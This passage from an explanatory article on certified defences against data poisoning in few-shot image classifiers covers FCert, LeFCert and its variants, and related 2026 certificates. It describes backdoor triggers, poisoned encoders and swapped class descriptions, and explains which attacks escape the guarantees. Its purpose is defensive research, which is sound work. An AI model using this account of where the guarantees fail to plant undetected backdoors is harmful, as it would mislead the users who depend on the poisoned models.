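With three altered photographs, LeFCert certified 92% of queries and FCert 70%. That difference, 11 of the 50 queries, is probably too large to be chance. A second test, with 100 queries per class but only one support set, gave a similar gap of 85% to 64%. With five altered photographs, half of a class of ten, LeFCert's certified accuracy was zero, as it was for the older methods.

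The study omits an important comparison with zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP uses only the class names, so its predictions stay the same even if an attacker alters the entire support set, and its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. On subjects that CLIP classifies well, such as cat and dog breeds, that accuracy might nearly match LeFCert's certified accuracy, and far exceed it once five photographs are poisoned. LeFCert is more clearly useful for subjects such as textures, which zero-shot CLIP often misclassifies.

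### Tiny changes and shared budgets

The guarantees of FCert and LeFCert stop at half of a class because they allow an altered photograph to have any features. LeFCert-L assumes that the attacker leaves the labels alone and can change each photograph only slightly. It replaces the photograph's features with the average features of 1,000 copies, each with different random noise. This averaging limits how fast the features can change. If **x** and **x′** are the original and altered photographs, σ is the strength of the noise and $f_s$ gives the averaged features, then

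$$\lVert f_s(\mathbf x)-f_s(\mathbf x')\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf x'\rVert$$

Lai and colleagues set σ to 1 and allowed changes of size 0.1, so each photograph's features can move by at most 0.08, where the encoder's feature vectors have length 1. The attacker can then do only limited damage even by altering most of a class. (The limit holds for the exact average, and a sample of 1,000 copies only estimates it.)

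The noise also makes the photographs harder to recognise, which lowered accuracy on clean data from 98% to 84%. LeFCert-LD recovers most of the loss by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before encoding each copy. It took about an hour to process ten episodes, compared with under six seconds for the basic method.

Changes of size 0.1 are very small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker could change only about 650 of them by one step each on the 0-to-255 scale. Liu's hidden backdoor may change every value by eight steps, which can add up to a change about 120 times as large. LeFCert-LD's 48% with seven altered photographs is therefore no protection against that attack.

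LeFCert-C keeps the original attacker but counts the damage across all queries together. An ordinary certificate considers each query alone, as if the attacker could alter different photographs for each one. But the attacker poisons the support set once, and all the queries share it. If one query is vulnerable only to changes in the weka class and another only to changes in the kea class, an attacker with a small budget can't cause both to be misclassified.

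The method tries every division of the attacker's budget among the classes and counts how many query predictions could change in the worst case. This raised certified accuracy on tieredImageNet from 85% to 91% when the attacker could alter three photographs, and from 71% to 85% with four. But in the three-photograph case, a user learns only that at least 91% of the predictions are both correct and safe, not which ones, so the guarantee is less useful to somebody who cares about one particular bird.

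### Certificates for other kinds of learning

New certificates in 2026 are mostly for larger datasets and other kinds of model, but some of their ideas could carry over to few-shot classification. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to data in which some items are known to be clean. A few-shot trainer could also separate verified examples from unverified ones. If three of the five photographs in every class have been verified, an attacker can have altered at most two per class, which is within FCert's limit. The winning class still needs a large enough lead, but the trainer no longer has to guess how many photographs are bad.

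*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to models that write text. Its defence provides guarantees, and it also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

FCert covers changes to the training data but not a trigger in the query. Rose and Oprea (2026) cover both in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Their certificate holds within combined limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to each, the changes to the labels and the size of the trigger. They train thousands of classifiers on random samples of the data with added noise, and add noise to the query too. Sampling leaves few altered examples in each training set, and the noise masks small changes in those that remain.

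When distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, this method certified over 45% of test images against an attacker who had altered 2% of the training images and could also add a small trigger. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. However, noise strong enough to mask large changes also makes images unrecognisable. On all ten digits, with a permitted change of 2 instead of 1, the guarantee was barely better than the one for unlimited changes.

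Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Training that many is easier in few-shot learning, where Wang and colleagues built 1,000 prototype classifiers in about 0.3 seconds. But the encoder would have to process every noisy copy of every photograph, and samples from a set of 25 would often miss a class.

### What the proofs take for granted

A certificate can't show whether any poison is present. The group gets the same kind of guarantee from a clean set as from one with two bad photographs in each class, and it still doesn't know which photographs to replace. A certified prediction can also be wrong. If the classifier would mistake an unusual kea for a kaka even with a clean support set, FCert may certify the mistake.

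FCert's guarantee applies to a photograph with a trigger, such as a kakapo with a yellow tag, but it ensures only that the photograph gets the label a classifier trained on clean data would give it. If the tag causes the clean classifier to mislabel the photograph too, the certified label is wrong. Liu's attack also alters all 25 support photographs, many more than FCert's guarantee allows.

The proofs also assume a clean encoder. A poisoned encoder could give every tagged kakapo the features of a typical weka. The query would then be close to all the weka photographs and far from all the kakapo photographs, so FCert would certify the label "weka" by a wide margin even though the support set was clean. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

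LeFCert also depends on the class names and assumes that an attacker can't change them. That is reasonable when the group types in five bird names itself. But if it takes descriptions of the birds from the same supplier as the photographs, someone could swap the descriptions of keas and kakas. Trimming would not help, because it removes unusual photographs and each class has only one text vector.
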